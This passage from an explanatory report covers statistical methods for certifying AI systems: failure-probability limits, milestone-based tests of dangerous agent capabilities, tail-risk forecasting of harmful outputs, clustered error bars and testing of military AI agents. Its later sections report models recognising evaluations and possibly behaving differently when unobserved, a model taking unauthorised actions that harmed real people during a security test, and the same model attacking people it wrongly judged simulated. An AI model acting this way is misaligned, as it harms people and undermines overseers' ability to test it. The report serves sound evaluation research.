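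Testers can avoid assuming independence by dividing the permitted error among the claims. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) does this for a certificate that covers a model's predictions and two properties of its explanations of them. With a total error of 5%, each of the three tests gets about 1.7%. A zero-failure test for a 1% limit would then need 408 trials instead of 299. If any of the three tests fails for a set of operating conditions, the certificate requires that the system not make a prediction under those conditions, and the system may have to hand the case to a person.

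### One certified number

Levy and Perl compare an acceptable failure probability to a speed limit. Some people die in accidents even when everyone obeys the limit, and society accepts this in return for faster travel. Developers already make a similar choice when they decide a system is good enough to sell, but they rarely publish the failure probability they accept. Stating it would let affected people object before the system is in use, and an outsider could refute the certificate by repeating the test. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make disagreements easier to locate and predictions easier to check.

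*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers also need a simple indicator of how trustworthy a system is, so that companies can compete on it. It proposes that independent certifiers base the indicator on continuing evidence from real use as well as tests before release.

A single failure probability leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. Two systems with the same probability may differ in how badly their failures hurt people and whom they hurt. The probability also applies only to the conditions tested, which buyers may forget once a product is certified. Levy and Perl's method, for example, excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

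Aviation is also a weaker precedent than Levy and Perl suggest, because regulators there do not ask developers to prove by testing that software meets the one-in-a-billion limit. An authority that sets a limit for AI should first check how many trials it would take to show that a system meets it. If that many trials are not feasible, a certificate would have to rest on assumptions like RoMA's normal curve.

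Choosing the limit is a political decision as well as a technical one. Levy and Perl want public deliberation and oppose leaving the choice to engineers or to companies that certify themselves. They admit that for uses such as emergency medicine there may be no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. Nessler and colleagues would derive the limit from a risk analysis during development, which uses the developer's knowledge but also lets the developer choose an easy target. In the US military framework that Kapusta, Jin and colleagues describe in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), decision-makers weigh the known residual risks, and the risk that they have misunderstood them, against their own tolerance. People outside the military who might be harmed have no formal role in that decision.

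Even a well-chosen limit gives little protection if developers can pick a lenient certifier. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* warns that industry may gain influence over certifiers, and recommends public oversight and regular checks that certifiers reach consistent verdicts. Honest certifiers can also pass a bad system by chance. If each has a 5% chance of passing it, a developer who tries ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one certificate. An authority could prevent this by requiring developers to register every test before it begins and publish the result.

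## What a clean test record says about an AI agent

A certified failure probability applies to a single use, but people may use an AI agent millions of times. Suppose an agent has no failures in 100 independent tests. The zero-failure bound on its failure probability p solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. The left-hand side is also the chance that the next 100 uses all succeed, so if p equals the bound, the chance of at least one failure in those uses is 95%.

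That is the worst case consistent with the test results. To lower it to 5%, testers need about 58 clean tests for every future use, or 58 million tests for a million uses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the agent failed.

### A harmful task in several steps

Some tests check whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, so the agent's success counts as a safety failure. Because agents rarely complete the whole task, Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing it into milestones, starting the agent from a prepared state before each one, and running it several times from each state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call it a clean sheet when the agent fails every one of these runs, and ask what that proves.

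In one model, an agent must pass k milestones in order and has B attempts, each at one milestone. If it succeeds, it moves to the next milestone, and if it fails, it returns to its last checkpoint, where its progress was saved. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent has 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 100,000. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, its chance is 99%.

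The upper bounds come from counting. Without checkpoints, the agent needs k successes in a row, and the winning run can start at any of B − k + 1 attempts. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ is the chance of passing the first milestone, and so on. With a checkpoint after every milestone, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, so the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts from B.

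Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to one of Phuong's published results. Two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, had each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". If a model passed each milestone with probability p, it would fail all 40 runs with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025, for 97.5% confidence, gives an upper limit of p ≈ 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Testers who recorded only whether the whole task succeeded would need about 61,000 runs without a success to support the same limit, so recording the intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

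The limit on attempts in a campaign depends on how much progress the model loses when an attempt fails. If Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow a 1% chance that the model ever completes the task, a clean test record justifies up to 169 attempts if the model must start over after each failure (185 with a more exact computer search), but only ten if it keeps all its progress. A model that kept its progress and passed each milestone 8.8% of the time would be almost certain to finish within 169 attempts.

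Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian method and reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the risk in a single complete trial. They did not address repeated trials. A risk of 1 in 2,700 per trial would grow to about 31% over 1,000 independent trials.

### How many clean runs a campaign needs

For large budgets and small risks, the total number of clean runs needed is roughly

ln(1/α) × [Bᵃ / (a! × ε)]^(1/k)

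where α is the accepted chance of certifying an unsafe agent, ε is the permitted chance of completing the task, and a is the number of stretches into which checkpoints divide it. The formula applies while the agent is unlikely to get through any one stretch within its budget. The table shows a task with four milestones, a million attempts, a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence. The middle row follows from the formula, and the other two are results from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues.

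| Checkpoints | Clean runs needed | Increase if the budget doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,200 | 19% |
| One, halfway | about 31,000 | 41% |
| After every milestone | about 16 million | 100% |

Checkpoints also affect how testers should divide their runs among milestones. Suppose the only checkpoint comes after the third of four milestones. In a million attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the last milestone even if it succeeds there only once in 1,000 attempts, so a clean test record at that milestone hardly changes the estimate of overall risk. The best plan divides nearly all the runs equally among the first three milestones.

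Testers can save more runs if they know that some steps, such as running a setup script, always succeed. If every failure sends the agent back to before the script, the agent uses an attempt to rerun it each time, which leaves fewer attempts for the steps that can fail. In an example with six steps, three of them certain to succeed, and a budget of 100 attempts, knowing this reduced the number of clean runs needed from 78 to 63.

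### When the steps are not independent

The savings come from multiplying four small probabilities. The method's strictest condition justifies this by requiring that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceed the chance measured in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Suppose a hidden factor, such as a weakness in the target's software, lets the agent pass every milestone in 8.8% of campaigns and none in the others. Tests of single milestones, each with a fresh target, would show a success rate of 8.8%. Multiplying the four rates would give 1 in 16,600, but the agent would complete the task in 8.8% of campaigns. Multiplying the failure rates of two neural networks is wrong for the same reason if they fail on the same difficult scenes.

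An agent also violates the condition if it learns from its failed attempts, and it might violate it if it reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates based on milestones can be lower than the success rate on the whole task. The model also assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their reanalysis conditional for these reasons, and testers cannot check the conditions from the tests alone.

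Multiplying success probabilities across milestones also helps less when the agent is more capable. Testers can skip milestones they expect the agent to pass and treat success there as certain, provided they choose which ones beforehand. If only one difficult milestone remains, 40 clean runs there put an upper bound of 8.8% on its success probability, the same bound that 40 clean runs of the whole task would give.

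### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so testers can learn more about a single prompt by recording how often it produces a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 random answers were drawn for each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

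Another model judged the answers, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, and each request had 10,000 answers, it would wrongly flag at least one answer for about 18% of requests. This could explain the whole Olmo result, though not the much larger one for Llama. Human reviewers should check the flagged answers before anyone quotes such figures.

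Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, as the Michigan team did for car crashes. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted the results to correct for the change. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. But they found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often users will encounter harmful answers.

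### Forecasting from the tail

The most dangerous prompts in use may be ones that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst prompts in use would be. They scored each test prompt's risk as the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful answer. They could usually calculate this from the model's probabilities for each word, without waiting for the model to produce that answer.

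They then looked at the tail, the few prompts with the highest scores. If p is the probability exceeded by only one prompt in n, they found that

−ln(−ln p)

rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger n. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros halves each time n grows tenfold. The line therefore predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 1 in 100, and one in 100,000 a risk above 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no harmful answer, yet its scores would warn of serious trouble at a larger scale.

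To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they missed by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used repeated answers instead of calculated probabilities, the average miss was a factor of about 1.5.

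The main forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they can't replace a 95% upper confidence bound. They can still help developers notice a growing risk before release and decide where to look for it.

The method relies on the tail keeping its shape beyond the tested prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual format that always defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing this format, in which case the fitted line will not reflect the problem. If the model then receives 100,000 prompts in use, the chance that at least one has this format is about 86%. The test prompts must also come from the same mix as the prompts in use, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

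Jones and colleagues checked no forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but they suggest that the line could be extended to billions of prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and the effect of a small error in the slope would grow with each one.

### Repeated runs and related questions

Testers who run the same prompt repeatedly learn about that prompt but much less about others. Suppose they run 100 prompts ten times each and see 50 failures in 1,000 runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. But if all the failures came from ten prompts that each failed half the time, the interval should be about 2.1% to 7.9%, because another sample of 100 prompts might contain five or fifteen such prompts.

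For such clusters of results, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences:

clustered error = √[ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here n is the total number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results, sᵢ and sⱼ, from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

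Miller applied the correction to three sets of test questions. In DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the corrected error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large for a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and 1.1 times as large for a set of school reading tests. Running each question more times cannot solve the problem, because it reduces only the randomness of the answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, even unlimited runs would leave a third of the original variance. Testers would need more questions to reduce it further.

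When Miller checked Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it computed the ordinary standard error correctly, but that standard error is appropriate only when the questions are independent. NIST's distinction between a fixed set of questions and the wider population also supports caution in using it. Bowyer and colleagues warn against error bars based on this standard error when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. If the data are clustered, it is safer to apply that threshold to the number of clusters.

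The correction fails for a clean record because, with no failures, every sᵢ equals the average, so every product is zero and so is the corrected error. Testers can instead apply the zero-failure bound to the number of clusters, as with the test images from 30 drives. For 100 prompts with ten clean runs each, the limit is then 3%, rather than the 0.3% obtained by counting all 1,000 runs separately.

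In a July 2026 security test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate on this challenge is about 10% to 36%. Because all 43 runs used the same challenge, they form a single cluster and cannot be used to estimate how much the rate varies across security challenges.

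UK AISI describes its counts of attempted cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. A count of zero is also a lower bound for the same reason.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also notes this result.

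Suppose a model passes all 299 of its tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only about 12 of the tests show how it behaves without suspicion. The upper bound on its failure probability when it is not suspicious is then 22% rather than 1%. The testers would have to run about 7,500 tests to get 299 in which the model is not suspicious.

Testers would also have to identify when the model suspected it was being tested, which is difficult if it did not say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has not noticed a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could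 tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Testers could use such a classifier to find tests that look realistic to the model, but these may also be easier, in which case their results would not represent all situations.

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the ordinary bound still applies. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from its effect on behaviour, and complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware but little about that effect. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, but this figure does not show whether those choices were safer or more dangerous as a result.

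A model that suspects a test may behave better, as many people expect, but it can also behave worse. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the July incident in which the model often attacked people after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model that concludes on invalid grounds that it is in a test can make the same mistake in real use.

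The testers could measure the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested, in random order, and comparing the failure rates. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power, they would need about 2,300 runs of each kind. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 of each. The tasks without clues must also be realistic enough that the model does not suspect a test, and such tasks are becoming hard to build.

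Without such an experiment, testers can only give a conditional bound. If the model fails at most r times as often in real use as under test, 299 clean tests support an upper bound of about r × 1% on its failure rate in real use. More clean tests of the same kind would lower the 1% but provide no information about r.

### Agents in military command

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether current methods can support such promises in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

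To draw a sample that represents real use, testers must assume that they can set limits to the system's possible behaviour, specify its inputs, and know which other systems it will connect to. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works, and may hand tasks to other agents that were added after the test. Its operational profile therefore depends partly on its own decisions.

Another three concern stability: that behaviour is repeatable, that test evidence stays current, and that the system's objective does not change. An agent with a memory can change from week to week without a software update. Small variations also build up, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 50-step task without error only 61% of the time.

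The seventh assumption is that tests of the parts support conclusions about the whole. Two agents can each produce a valid plan, yet the plans may conflict. The last assumption is that a human can supervise the system. Supervision becomes harder when agents delegate tasks to each other and leave the operator less time to intervene. Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing supervision, so their study does not establish how much protection an operator provides.

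Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems will behave, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers could limit an agent to a defined type of mission, enforce some rules while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Some evidence can come only from monitoring the agent in service. They therefore want test evidence to have an expiry condition, and a named person or body to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For an agent with a memory, the evidence could expire a set number of days after the last test, even if nobody has changed the agent's software.
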